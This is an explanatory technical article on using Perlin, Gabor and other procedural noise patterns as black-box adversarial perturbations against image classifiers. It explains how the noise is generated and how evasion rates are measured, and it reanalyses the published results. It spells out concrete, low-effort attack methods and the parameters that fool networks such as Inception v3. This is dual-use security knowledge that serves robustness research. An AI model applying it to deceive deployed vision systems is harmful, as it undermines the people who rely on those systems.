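# Perlin noise and other procedural noise as adversarial inputs to neural networks

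## Adversarial perturbations and how their effect is measured

Procedural noise is an image pattern computed from a short formula with a few parameters and a random seed. Perlin noise is the best-known form. Film and computer graphics artists use procedural noise to draw natural-looking textures such as marble, cloud and wood. In 2018 researchers reported that such patterns, chosen almost at random and added faintly to a photograph, change the output of many image-recognition networks. Most direct experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used networks of that time.

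### Image classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, output 1,000 probabilities. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a cat, to which the classifier assigns 0.706 for "tabby" and 0.221 for "tiger cat". Adding a faint noise pattern lowers "tabby" to 0.157 and makes "shower curtain" the prediction, with 0.236, although a person still sees a cat in the altered picture.

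Most of the networks in these experiments are convolutional, so their early layers detect small local patterns. In an example from CS231n, a Stanford course on neural networks for images, a filter of 5 × 5 pixels slides over a colour image. At each position, the layer multiplies the filter's 75 numbers (25 pixels in three colours) by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a grid called the activation map, which has large values where the image resembles the filter. Six filters produce six maps, which become the input to the next layer. The MIT Open Learning Library gives a one-dimensional example. When the filter −1, 1, −1 slides along the row 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0, the output is highest, at 1, over the lone 1 with a 0 on either side, and lowest, at −2, over the lone 0 between two 1s. In a real network, the filters' numbers are learned during training.

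An adversarial example is an input that closely resembles an ordinary one but gets a different prediction. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the term in roughly this way and still lists protection against such inputs as an open problem. The perturbation is the part the attacker adds.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can use them to calculate which pixel changes do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the network's outputs. Some attackers build a stand-in network, work out a perturbation on it, and hope the perturbation also works on the real target. Co and colleagues generally call this "grey-box", while *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls it "black-box".

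A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Random procedural noise is untargeted. It is also strictly black-box, because the attacker needs only the network's top label, and only to check whether the noise worked.

### The size of a perturbation

Attackers and defenders both need to measure how closely an adversarial image resembles the original. They usually treat the perturbation s as a list of changes, one for each colour value of each pixel, measured on a scale of 0 to 255, and take a norm of that list. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |sᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A budget of ε allows any perturbation whose ℓ∞ norm is at most ε.

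The two norms can differ greatly when a perturbation changes many values. Inception v3, a convolutional network used in many of the noise experiments, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, which is 268,203 values. If an attacker changes one value by 16, both norms are 16, but if the attacker changes every value by 16, the ℓ∞ norm is still 16 and the ℓ2 norm is about 8,286.

Co and colleagues set ε = 16, about 6% of the scale. They chose the ℓ∞ norm because it is easy to impose on noise patterns and common in the literature. The norm is still common. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) observe in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* that most work defaults to ℓ2, ℓ∞ or ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes) without examining the choice, and that researchers often set the size of the attack arbitrarily.

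The norm is meant to ensure that a person hardly notices the change, but it does this badly. For noise patterns, much of the problem lies in spatial frequency, the number of cycles of light and dark per pixel. Stripes that are five pixels light, then five pixels dark, repeat every ten pixels, so their spatial frequency is 0.1 cycles per pixel. Stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next have a spatial frequency of 0.5, the highest that a pixel grid can hold. Real textures contain many frequencies at once, and a Fourier transform gives the strength of each. Co and colleagues often use "frequency" to mean edge frequency, which is how often edges follow one another across the pattern and need not change with spatial frequency.

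If both sets of stripes now go up and down by 16, they have the same ℓ∞ norm and the same ℓ2 norm, but the coarse ones are much easier to see. Human sensitivity to stripes peaks near 4 cycles per degree of visual angle, according to the figures in *Beauty and the beholder*, a study of visual preference, and it falls steeply for finer stripes. On an ordinary desktop monitor at arm's length, a 299-pixel image fills around 8 degrees, so the ten-pixel stripes come to nearly 4 cycles per degree and the one-pixel stripes to about 19. Sensitivity also declines, though gently, for stripes much broader than ten pixels, so coarser patterns are not always easier to see.

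Two patterns with the same ε can differ in how visible they are. Co and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their experiment and suggest that frequency could be an extra constraint.

Pixel norms can also be poor measures of visibility for perturbations other than stripes. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked people to increase a perturbation until the picture looked just noticeably different, and kept the data of the 42 participants who passed their attention checks. On a photograph of a cat, the median participant noticed a change to a block of 8 × 12 pixels at an ℓ∞ norm of 35, and a change to a block of 101 × 101 pixels at 12. A budget of 16 would therefore allow a
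change to the larger block that most people see. On a photograph of a macaw, people noticed fine-grained attack noise at an ℓ2 norm of about 1,049, but noticed a shift of every value towards mid-grey only at about 4,402. The smooth change was harder to spot, so the idea that coarse perturbations are more visible may not hold for changes that have no pattern of their own.

One of their comparisons is evidence against every pixel norm as a measure of visibility. They changed 288 red values in the cat picture, either at scattered points or around the eyes, by the same amount at each point. Any pixel norm gives these two perturbations the same size at the same strength, but participants noticed the scattered changes at a median strength of 62 and the changes around the eyes at 37.

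Norms can also overstate how noticeable a change is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that slightly shifting or rotating a whole image produces a large norm, although people barely see the difference.

### Universal perturbations

Early attacks computed a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single fixed pattern, called a universal perturbation, can change a network's output on most images.

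Their white-box method starts from an empty pattern and goes through a set of training images one at a time. For each image whose label the current pattern does not already change, it finds the smallest extra change that pushes the image across the decision boundary (the border, in the space of all possible images, between regions with different labels), adds it to the pattern, and adjusts the result to stay within the size limit. It repeats the pass until the pattern changes enough labels.

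With an ℓ∞ limit of 10, the finished patterns changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images, depending on which of six networks classified them. For comparison, the images had an average ℓ∞ norm of about 250. The patterns also carried over between networks. One computed for VGG-19 changed more than 53% of labels on each of the other five.

On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changed about 85% of labels, while random vectors of the same length changed 10%, so size alone does not explain the effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the difference to geometry. They collected the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many images and found that these lie mostly in a small shared subspace. A random direction confined to 100 dimensions of that subspace changed nearly 38% of labels on new images.

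That partly explains why one pattern works on many photographs, but not why the patterns look the way they do. They have a visible texture when enlarged for viewing. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made five of them for the same network by shuffling the training images, and the five look alike even though, pixel by pixel, they have almost nothing in common (the normalised inner product of any two is at most 0.1). Two draws from one noise function would similarly look alike but differ pixel by pixel.

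Co and colleagues noticed that the textures in universal perturbations, which they described as "currently unexplained", look like the noise used in computer graphics. They guessed that graphics noise might itself work as a universal perturbation. If so, an attacker would not need the network's weights or any training images. They tried Perlin noise, which interpolates between random gradients on a grid, and Gabor noise, which sums many copies of one small striped patch.

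Research on universal perturbations has since moved to other kinds of network. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists extensions to object detection and to segmentation, which means labelling an image region by region. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* pairs a universal image pattern with a fixed word substitution to attack models that match pictures with text, and still limits the pattern by its ℓ∞ norm. Both papers concern optimised patterns, so they don't show whether random procedural noise works on such models.

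### Counting misclassified images

Co and colleagues use three measures, all of which compare the network's prediction with the true label of the image.

- The universal evasion rate belongs to one pattern. It is the share of all test images that the network misclassifies when that pattern is on them.
- The input-specific evasion rate belongs to a set of patterns. It is the share of images for which at least one pattern in the set causes a misclassification. Adding patterns to the set can only raise it, so the size of the set matters (theirs had 1,000 Perlin and 1,000 Gabor patterns).
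- Average sensitivity belongs to one image. It is the share of the patterns in the set that lead to a misclassification of that image.

Because the universal evasion rate is based on comparing predictions with the true labels, it includes images that the network gets wrong both with and without the noise. A blank pattern would therefore have a universal evasion rate equal to the network's ordinary error rate.

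On Inception v3 that error was 22.3% of the 5,000 test images, and the best Perlin pattern had a universal evasion rate of 73.2%. Images that were already misclassified account for at most 22.3 of the 73.2 points, so at least 50.9 points come from images that the network had classified correctly. Correctly classified images made up 77.7% of the set, so the pattern caused the network to misclassify at least 50.9 / 77.7 of them, or about 65%. The true figure is higher if the noise corrected some wrong predictions.

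The correction lowers the best Perlin evasion rate but widens the gap between Perlin noise and random pixel noise. Random noise had a median universal evasion rate of 27.0% on the same network, about 37% of the best Perlin rate. Subtracting the clean error leaves 4.7 points, or 6% of the correctly classified images, compared with 65% for Perlin noise.

The correction matters less for input-specific evasion because the rates are so high. The 1,000 Perlin patterns reached an evasion rate of 93.6% on Inception v3. In a later experiment, Co and colleagues excluded images that were already misclassified and reported a success rate of 91.6%.

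Their work on Gabor noise counts differently. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, ignore the true label and count an evasion whenever the prediction changes. The fooling ratio of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues does the same. The two ways of counting agree on images that the network first got right and disagree on some of the others:

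| Prediction without noise | Prediction with noise | Evasion by true label? | Evasion by changed prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | no | no |
| right | wrong | yes | yes |
| wrong | same wrong class | yes | no |
| wrong | another wrong class | yes | yes |
| wrong | right | no | yes |

Both papers use the term "universal evasion" for their results, but the rates are not directly comparable. For Gabor noise on Inception v3, the median is 49.1% in the 2018 paper and 34.9% in the 2019 paper. For random noise, the medians are 27.0% and 13.2%. Part of the gap comes from how evasion was counted, and part from the perturbation budget, which was 16 in 2018 and 12 in 2019. The Gabor parameters also came from different ranges. Converting one set of rates into the other would require the predictions for each image.

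"Average sensitivity" also means different things in different papers. In the Gabor paper, Co and colleagues take the largest change in any class probability and average it over the patterns, whether or not the top label changes. For the cat and its one noise pattern, the probability of "tabby" changes most, falling from 0.706 to 0.157, so the average sensitivity is 0.549. Under the 2018 definition, the same cat and pattern count as one misclassification.

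## How procedural noise patterns are generated

Ken Perlin wrote his noise function in 1983, after working on the film *Tron*, because he disliked the machine-like look of computer graphics. Real stone and cloud have irregular detail that is tedious to draw by hand, and random pixels look like television static instead. *Implementing Improved Perlin Noise* describes the effect he wanted as static blurred to remove its fine detail, and gives the hills and valleys of sand dunes as an example. He also wanted the same coordinates to give the same value every time, and the pattern to look alike in every direction.

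*State of the Art in Procedural Noise Functions* (Lagae et al., 2010) sorts noise functions into three families. Lattice gradient noise, which includes Perlin noise, interpolates between random values or gradients on a grid. Sparse convolution noise, which includes Gabor noise, sums many small patches at random positions. Explicit noise is an image computed in advance and stored. Co and colleagues left explicit noise out of their attack because of the memory it needs. The other two families take a few kilobytes of code, and a program can compute any pixel without computing the rest.

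### Perlin noise at one point

*Simplex noise demystified* (Gustavson, 2005) explains how two-dimensional Perlin noise is generated. A square grid covers the image, with lines 60 pixels apart, for example. Each grid point has a gradient, an arrow of length 1 in a random direction. The noise is zero at every grid point, and the arrow sets the direction and steepness of its slope there. Between grid points, the noise is a blend of the slopes from the four nearest grid points.

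The directions at the grid points only have to look random. A program keeps a shuffled list Q of the numbers 0 to 255 and assigns the number Q[Q[i] + j] to the grid point (i, j). In the list that Gustavson prints, Q[5] is 15, Q[15] is 225 and Q[16] is 140, so the point (5, 0) gets 225 and its neighbour (5, 1) gets 140. With eight directions, numbered 0 to 7, each point's direction is the remainder when its number is divided by 8, which is 1 for the first point and 4 for the second. Gustavson considers 8 or 16 directions enough in two dimensions. Shuffling the list again gives a new pattern of the same kind.

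To find the noise at the pixel 15 across and 30 down, divide by the grid spacing. The pixel is at (0.25, 0.5) in a cell whose sides have length 1. For each corner of the cell, take the offset from the corner to the pixel and form its dot product with the corner's gradient (multiply the horizontal parts, multiply the vertical parts, and add). With four gradients chosen for illustration, the results are:

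| Corner | Gradient | Offset to the pixel | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| top left | (1, 0) | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| top right | (0, 1) | (−0.75, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| bottom left | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.25, −0.5) | −0.177 |
| bottom right | (−1, 0) | (−0.75, −0.5) | 0.75 |

Each dot product is the height the pixel would have if the slope at that corner continued in a straight line. The last step blends the four heights, with weights from the fade curve

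f(t) = 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³.

The pixel is a quarter of the way across the cell, and f(0.25) is 0.104. Along the top, the blend is therefore 0.896 × 0.25 + 0.104 × 0.5 = 0.276. Along the bottom it is 0.896 × (−0.177) + 0.104 × 0.75 = −0.081. The pixel is halfway down and f(0.5) is 0.5, so the noise value is the average of these two, about 0.098. (Gustavson's printed formula has the two weights the wrong way round, but his code has them in this order.)

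Linear interpolation would have used a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.104. The fade curve keeps the result closer to the nearer corner's value and flattens out at both ends, so neighbouring cells join without a crease. Perlin first used the simpler curve 3t² − 2t³, which also flattens out, but its second derivative, 6 − 12t, jumps from −6 at the end of one cell to 6 at the start of the next. When the noise is used to add bumps to a surface, this jump causes visible grid-like marks, because the light on a bump depends on its slope. The newer curve has first and second derivatives of zero at both ends.

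*Noise*, a section of the textbook *Physically Based Rendering*, describes Perlin noise as a smooth surface that is zero at the grid points and has a given slope at each. In two dimensions, its values stay within ±0.707 and reach those limits only if all four gradients of a cell point straight at the centre or straight away from it. With a 60-pixel grid, the pattern has soft light and dark patches tens of pixels wide.

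### Octaves and fractal sums

The grid spacing is the wavelength λ, and Co and colleagues set it separately for the two directions, as λx and λy. With λx = 60 and λy = 20, the patches are about three times as wide as they are high. To add detail, they sum several layers, called octaves, and each new octave has twice the spatial frequency of the one before. If p is the noise function from the last section and Ω is the number of octaves, the sum is

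S(x, y) = Σ p(2ⁿ⁻¹x/λx, 2ⁿ⁻¹y/λy), for n = 1 to Ω.

With λ = 60 in both directions and four octaves, the grids have spacings of 60, 30, 15 and 7.5 pixels.

In a typical fractal sum used in graphics, each octave has half the amplitude of the one before, so the first octave sets the broad shapes and the finer ones that follow roughen them only slightly. The result looks like soft fog or cloud, and attackers have used such sums to imitate real fog. Perlin's "turbulence" function is a variant that takes the absolute value of each octave and divides it by the octave's frequency. Taking the absolute value folds the negative parts upwards and leaves a crease wherever the noise crosses zero, which is good for crinkled surfaces and the veins in marble.

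The formula printed in the paper by Co and colleagues does not reduce the height of later octaves, so it gives all four the same height. They also report that going beyond four octaves makes a negligible difference to the image. This would be odd if the fifth octave were as strong as the first, so their program may well have made the later octaves fainter. The octaves' relative heights affect the sharpness of the pattern. At equal height, the fourth octave is eight times as steep as the first, because it fits the same rise into an eighth of the distance. If each octave has half the height of the one before, all four are equally steep.

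### The sine colour map

Up to this point the pattern is smooth, at least with one octave or a normal fractal sum. Co and colleagues then pass the noise through a sine function:

G(x, y) = sin(2πφS(x, y)).

A sine colour map uses a sine wave to convert each noise value to a shade. It was chosen to produce distinct bands and a high frequency of edges. The number φ sets how many times the sine wave repeats as the noise rises by 1. All pixels with the same noise value get the same shade, so the bands follow lines of equal noise, like contour lines on a map. The bands crowd together where the noise changes quickly and widen into blobs around its peaks and troughs.

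To draw marble, Perlin also used a sine function, but he applied it to the horizontal position plus turbulence, which gives wavy stripes across the image. Co and colleagues leave out the position term, so their bands curve around the peaks in the noise and often close into loops.

The sine function removes most of the smoothness. Moving one pixel changes S by its slope, so the sine wave advances by φ times the slope. The local spatial frequency, in cycles per pixel, is therefore

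local frequency = φ × slope of S.

For one octave with λ = 60, the slope at every grid point is exactly 1/60 per pixel, because the gradients have length 1, and it is usually of similar size elsewhere. With a slope of 1/60, the bands are spaced as follows:

| φ | Cycles per pixel | Distance from one light band to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 60 pixels |
| 6 | 0.1 | 10 pixels |
| 15 | 0.25 | 4 pixels |
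| 30 | 0.5 | 2 pixels, the finest a pixel grid can hold |
| 40 | 0.67 | would be 1.5 pixels, but appears as 3 |

The last row shows aliasing. If a wave completes more than half a cycle between one pixel and the next, the pixels are too far apart to capture it and show a coarser wave instead. Perlin warns against adding frequencies this high to a texture, because they make it speckle when it moves without improving its quality. Co and colleagues allow φ to be as large as the side of the image, which is 299 for Inception v3. With λ = 60, this gives about 5 cycles per pixel, ten times the half-cycle limit.

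Adding octaves has the same effect as increasing φ. With λ = 60 and φ = 6, one octave gives bands about 10 pixels apart. Four octaves of equal height typically make the slope about nine times as steep, which puts the bands too close together for the pixel grid to show. If each octave is half as high as the one before, the slope only about doubles, and the bands are around 5 pixels apart.

Suppose an attacker scales plain Perlin noise so that its highest possible value equals the budget of 16. The example pixel at (15, 30) then changes by 2.2 brightness levels and its right-hand neighbour by 2.7. If the attacker instead applies the sine colour map with φ = 6 and multiplies by 16, the first pixel changes by −8.2 and the second by −15.7. The difference between the two changes grows from half a brightness level to more than seven.

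Co and colleagues finish by clipping the perturbation to the range −ε to ε, adding it to the photograph, and clipping the sum to the range 0 to 255. A sine wave runs from −1 to 1, so with ε = 16 the first clipping has no effect unless the program first scales the wave up. Multiplying the wave by 16 keeps its rounded shape. Multiplying it by 160 and then clipping would leave about 94% of it at one limit or the other, with abrupt steps between light and dark.

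Such clipping shows how edge frequency differs from spatial frequency. Rounded bands 10 pixels apart and hard-edged stripes of five light and five dark pixels have the same edge frequency, with an edge every 5 pixels. But if the rounded bands are straight and even, their Fourier transform has only one component, at 0.1 cycles per pixel, while the stripes also have weaker components at 0.3 and 0.5.

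The sine colour map also uses more of the budget. Plain Perlin noise is near zero over much of the image, so if its highest possible value is 16, the root-mean-square change is only about 5, compared with about 11 for a sine wave of amplitude 16. On an Inception v3 image with the same change in all three colours, the ℓ2 norm rises from roughly 2,500 to roughly 5,900 within the same budget of 16. The random noise that Co and colleagues use for comparison reaches the maximum of 8,286 because they set each of its colour values to either −16 or 16.

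The best-known "Perlin" attack therefore mostly adds banded patterns with many edges to a photograph, and produces soft clouds only when φ is very small. Its success rates are poor evidence of how smooth Perlin noise would affect the same networks.

The bands also differ from ordinary noise in ways that their frequencies do not capture. According to Lagae and colleagues, most noise functions have values that roughly follow a bell curve, and the strength of each frequency then fully describes their statistics. After the sine colour map, many values are near the two extremes, and long stretches of each band line up. A pattern without continuous bands could have the same mix of frequencies.

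### Gabor noise

Gabor noise starts from stripes, so it needs no sine colour map. Its building block is the Gabor kernel, a small patch of stripes that fades out from the centre. Co and colleagues write it in 2018 as

g(x, y) = e^(−πσ²(x² + y²)) · cos[(2π/λ)(x cos ω + y sin ω)].

The cosine produces parallel stripes, where λ is the distance from one light stripe to the next and ω is the direction in which the stripes repeat. The exponential makes the stripes fade with distance from the centre. With λ = 10, ω = 0 and σ = 0.05, the patch has a value of 1 at the centre, −0.82 five pixels to the side, 0.46 at ten pixels and 0.04 at twenty, so only a few stripes are visible.

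The noise is the sum of copies of this patch around random points (xᵢ, yᵢ). Co and colleagues use enough points to cover the whole image and give every copy the same σ and λ, which makes the texture uniform. They also add a whole number ξ that controls isotropy, meaning how evenly the stripes cover all directions:

S(x, y) = (1/ξ) Σₙ Σᵢ g(x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ; σ, λ, ω + nπ/ξ), for n = 1 to ξ.

The stripes run in ξ evenly spaced directions, so two sets cross at right angles when ξ = 2, and twelve sets lie 15 degrees apart when ξ = 12. Raising ξ above 12 makes almost no further difference.

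Where patches overlap, their stripes strengthen or weaken each other depending on how they line up. If λ is 10 pixels and two patches lie 10 pixels apart across the stripes, their light stripes coincide and the pattern gets stronger. If they lie 5 pixels apart, the light stripes of one fall on the dark stripes of the other and largely cancel. The raw sum therefore has strong stripes in some places and faint ones in others. Co and colleagues even out these differences with an algorithm by Fabrice Neyret and Eric Heitz that normalises the variance, so that the stripes range from the lowest to the highest values throughout the image.

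Variance normalisation raises the edge frequency of Gabor noise without moving the stripes closer together, because it strengthens faint stripes that hardly counted as edges. Co and colleagues also tried the sine colour map on Gabor noise, which hid the structure of the patches, and variance normalisation on Perlin noise, which produced flat images with few edges.

The two papers describe λ differently. In the 2018 formula, λ is a wavelength, so a larger λ gives broader stripes. In *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* (2019), Co and colleagues write cos[2πλ(x cos ω + y sin ω)] and call λ a frequency, which would make the stripes narrower as λ grows. But they also say that λ corresponds to the thickness of the bands, and they draw it from 1.5 to 9. These values are probably wavelengths too, because nearly all of them make sense as wavelengths in pixels, while as frequencies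 they would all be far above the limit of 0.5 cycles per pixel. A remark in the same paper about λ below 0.3 remains puzzling, since that is outside the range they drew from.

Both papers have a similar problem with σ, which Co and colleagues call the width of the patch, although a larger σ makes the patch narrower in the printed formulas. At σ = 1.5, the lowest value in the 2019 range, the patch's strength one pixel from the centre would be less than a thousandth of its strength at the centre, and no stripes would be left. Their reported values for σ make more sense as widths in pixels.

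The 2019 experiment also omits ξ and uses stripes in a single direction, which corresponds to ξ = 1 in the earlier paper.

### Simplex noise and Worley noise

Perlin introduced simplex noise in 2001 to replace his original function. It uses a grid of equilateral triangles instead of squares, so each pixel depends on three corners rather than four. The saving grows quickly with the number of dimensions, reaching 5 corners instead of 16 in four dimensions. To find the triangle containing a pixel, the program skews the coordinates so that pairs of triangles become squares, rounds down to find the square, and checks which half the pixel is in. It then adds up the corners' contributions without interpolating. Each contribution is the dot product of gradient and offset, multiplied by (0.5 − d²)⁴, where d is the distance to the corner, and it is zero once d² exceeds 0.5. The cutoff distance of 0.707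 equals the height of a triangle, so a corner's influence ends at the opposite side. Gustavson reports that simplex noise has no noticeable directional artefacts, whereas the square grid of the older noise can be visible. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, used simplex noise as an attack, with a grid step of 40 pixels in their example images. They thought that the visual flaws of Perlin noise might also weaken it as an attack. Their printed algorithm uses the sum of the contributions directly, without a sine colour map, so the pattern is much closer to soft noise than to the bands of Co and colleagues. They also made versions from three- and four-dimensional simplex noise. These have different textures, because a slice through higher-dimensional simplex noise does not look the same as simplex noise computed directly in fewer dimensions.

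To generate Worley noise, a program scatters points over the image at random and sets the brightness of each pixel by its distance to the nearest point, without using gradients. If the two nearest points are 5 and 10 pixels away, the pixel gets the value 5, which the program then rescales to a shade of grey. The image divides into cells, one around each point, that are dark in the middle and get lighter towards the border. Brightness changes at a steady rate inside a cell, but at the border the nearest point changes and the slope reverses, which leaves a sharp ridge. Worley noise is therefore continuous but not smooth, and it has these ridges even without a colour map. Yan and colleagues used 50 or 100 points in their examples. On a 299 × 299 pixel image, 100 points would be about 30 pixels apart on average. Their algorithm also colours the points pure red, which adds isolated dots to the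 grey cells.

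## How random Perlin and Gabor patterns affect image classifiers

To test whether graphics noise works as a universal perturbation, Co and colleagues generated 1,000 random Perlin patterns and 1,000 random Gabor patterns and added each one, with a perturbation limit of ε = 16, to 5,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, which is not used for training. Five networks classified the results. VGG-19 and ResNet-50 take images of 224 × 224 pixels, while Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2 take 299 × 299. The fifth was an adversarially trained model, a copy of Inception ResNet v2 that Florian Tramèr and colleagues had trained further on attacked images to make it more robust.

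The baseline was 10,000 random-pixel patterns. These have a larger ℓ2 norm than banded Perlin noise, so if Perlin noise causes more errors, the size of the change can't be the reason.

"Random" here means that each parameter was drawn uniformly from a range. For Perlin noise, the two wavelengths (λ) and the sine frequency φ could each be as large as the side of the image, and the number of octaves ranged from one to four. These ranges favour fine bands. With one octave, the local frequency is roughly φ/λ cycles per pixel. Because φ and λ are drawn from the same range, this ratio exceeds 0.5, the threshold for aliasing, three times out of four. By the printed formula, then, aliasing affects most of the Perlin patterns, and soft or broadly banded ones are a minority.

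### One pattern on many images

On Inception v3, the universal evasion rates were as follows:

| Percentile of patterns | Random pixels | Gabor | Perlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| weakest | 26.0% | 24.7% | 26.4% |
| 25th | 26.8% | 39.9% | 47.2% |
| median | 27.0% | 49.1% | 57.7% |
| 75th | 27.1% | 53.3% | 63.7% |
| strongest | 27.9% | 61.8% | 73.2% |

The choice of random-pixel pattern hardly matters, since the error rates caused by the weakest and strongest of 10,000 differ by less than two percentage points. Perlin patterns vary much more, but three quarters of them produce an error rate of at least 47.2%, counting images the network gets wrong even without noise. The median Perlin pattern makes the network misclassify at least 46% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with at least 34% for the median Gabor pattern and 6% for random pixels.

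Some procedural patterns have almost no effect on the classifier. The weakest Gabor pattern raises the error only 2.4 points above the clean error, and the weakest Perlin pattern produces an error slightly below the random-pixel median. Gabor patterns tend to fall into a group with high evasion rates and a group with low ones, most visibly on the two versions of Inception ResNet v2. The wavelength λ is the Gabor parameter most closely related to the evasion rate.

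In their separate Gabor paper, with its budget of 12 and much narrower range of λ, Co and colleagues tested 1,000 Gabor patterns and 1,000 random-pixel patterns on 5,000 images. The rates count changed predictions:

| Network | Gabor, 25th percentile | Gabor, median | Gabor, 75th percentile | Random pixels, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 49.3% | 55.5% | 61.5% | 21.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 44.3% | 46.8% | 50.1% | 25.8% |
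| Inception v3 | 32.8% | 34.9% | 36.9% | 13.2% |

On each network, the median Gabor pattern changes the prediction roughly two to three times as often as random pixels do. It also shifts the class probabilities more on VGG-19, where the largest change in any class probability averages 39.1 percentage points over all images, compared with 13.9 for random pixels.

The middle half of the Gabor patterns spans only about 4 points on Inception v3, compared with more than 13 in the main experiment. The narrower range of λ probably explains most of this difference. Once the stripes are a few pixels wide, their exact width and direction seem to have little effect on that network.

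ResNet-50 changes its prediction more often than VGG-19 under random pixels, but less often under Gabor noise. Ranking these two networks by their robustness to random pixels would therefore give the wrong order for Gabor noise.

### Transfer between networks

Co and colleagues give the universal evasion rates of one Perlin pattern on all five networks. Its rate on Inception v3 equals the highest in the percentile table, so it is probably the strongest of the 1,000 patterns on that network. The last column applies the correction for ordinary errors.

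| Network | Error without noise | Error with the pattern | Correctly classified images lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 70% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | 66% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | 48% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% | 32% |

Random Perlin and Gabor patterns fool VGG-19 and ResNet-50 more often than Inception v3. A pattern's evasion rates on any two networks have a correlation of at least 0.80. For Perlin noise, the adversarially trained network responds somewhat differently from the others because its training partly protected it against the finely banded patterns that work best on them.

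The more accurate networks in this table are also more robust, which Co and colleagues found unsurprising. But five networks are weak evidence for a general rule, especially since three of them belong to the Inception family and two of those share an architecture.

In the Gabor paper, Co and colleagues also tested transfer in the other direction, from the most sensitive network to the others. They took the ten patterns that changed the most predictions on VGG-19, where each changed about 70% to 71%. The same ten changed 50.7% to 53.4% of predictions on ResNet-50 and 37.9% to 39.4% on Inception v3. These rates are above the 75th percentile for each network, so choosing a pattern on VGG-19 helps. On Inception v3, however, the gain over the median pattern is only 3 to 5 points, and an attacker who took any Gabor pattern from the same range would do nearly as well.

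This transfer is less surprising because all five networks were trained on ImageNet by similar methods and have convolutional layers. Co and colleagues think these shared features probably explain the transfer, but their experiment did not vary any of them separately.

### Many patterns on one image

An attacker targeting one photograph can try pattern after pattern until the network misclassifies it. The input-specific evasion rate measures how often this works. The last column below counts an attack as successful only if the true class drops out of the network's five most probable classes.

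| Network | No noise | Random pixels | Gabor | Perlin | Perlin, true class outside top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 57.1% | 97.7% | 98.3% | 92.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 55.7% | 96.2% | 96.3% | 85.3% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 46.8% | 89.2% | 93.6% | 79.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 38.7% | 81.1% | 87.0% | 66.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 37.5% | 72.7% | 79.4% | 53.6% |

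The 98.3% figure for VGG-19 is the share of images for which at least one of 1,000 Perlin patterns led to a wrong label. The rates for single patterns are lower, at most about 90% on any network, and reaching 98.3% can take up to 1,000 attempts per image.

Random pixels had ten times as many attempts, since the baseline consisted of 10,000 patterns, and still did far worse.

ImageNet has many pairs of similar classes, such as "tabby" and "tiger cat", so noise could raise the error rate just by making a network confuse one with the other. The stricter count addresses this by including an image only if its true class falls out of the top five. The cat in the first section would not count, because "tabby" was still in second place behind "shower curtain". Even by this count, some Perlin pattern pushes the true class out of the top five for more than half the images on every network. Without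 noise, this happens for 4.5% to 9.5% of images, and the random-pixel patterns raise it to between 12.1% and 29.5%.

In the experiment, 6.4% of images kept the correct label under all 1,000 Perlin patterns, so images must differ greatly in how easily noise affects them. If all images were equally vulnerable and each pattern were an independent try with the median success rate on Inception v3, 57.7%, six patterns would be enough to cause an error on more than 99% of images.

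The average sensitivity of each image confirms this. For every network and both kinds of noise, Co and colleagues found one large group of images that most patterns affect and another that hardly any affect, with the rest spread fairly evenly in between. The sensitive group includes some images that the network gets wrong even without noise.

The Gabor paper avoids the problem by counting changed predictions, and the split is still there. The table gives the share of the 1,000 Gabor patterns that changed an image's label:

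| Network | Image at the 25th percentile | Median image | Image at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 19.8% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 45.1% | 84.6% |
| VGG-19 | 18.4% | 60.2% | 90.0% |

On Inception v3, a quarter of the images keep their label under at least 997 of the 1,000 random Gabor patterns, while another quarter change label under at least 656. The average evasion rate is about 35%, but for most images the chance that a random pattern changes the label is either much lower or much higher.

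The same images tend to be sensitive to both kinds of noise. On each network, an image's average sensitivity to Perlin noise correlates with its sensitivity to Gabor noise at 0.89 to 0.92. Image sensitivity also correlates across networks, at 0.79 or more between the Inception networks and at 0.56 to 0.81 when VGG-19 or ResNet-50 is compared with the other networks. These figures come from the main experiment, which included images that several networks get wrong without noise, and those images raise the correlations somewhat.

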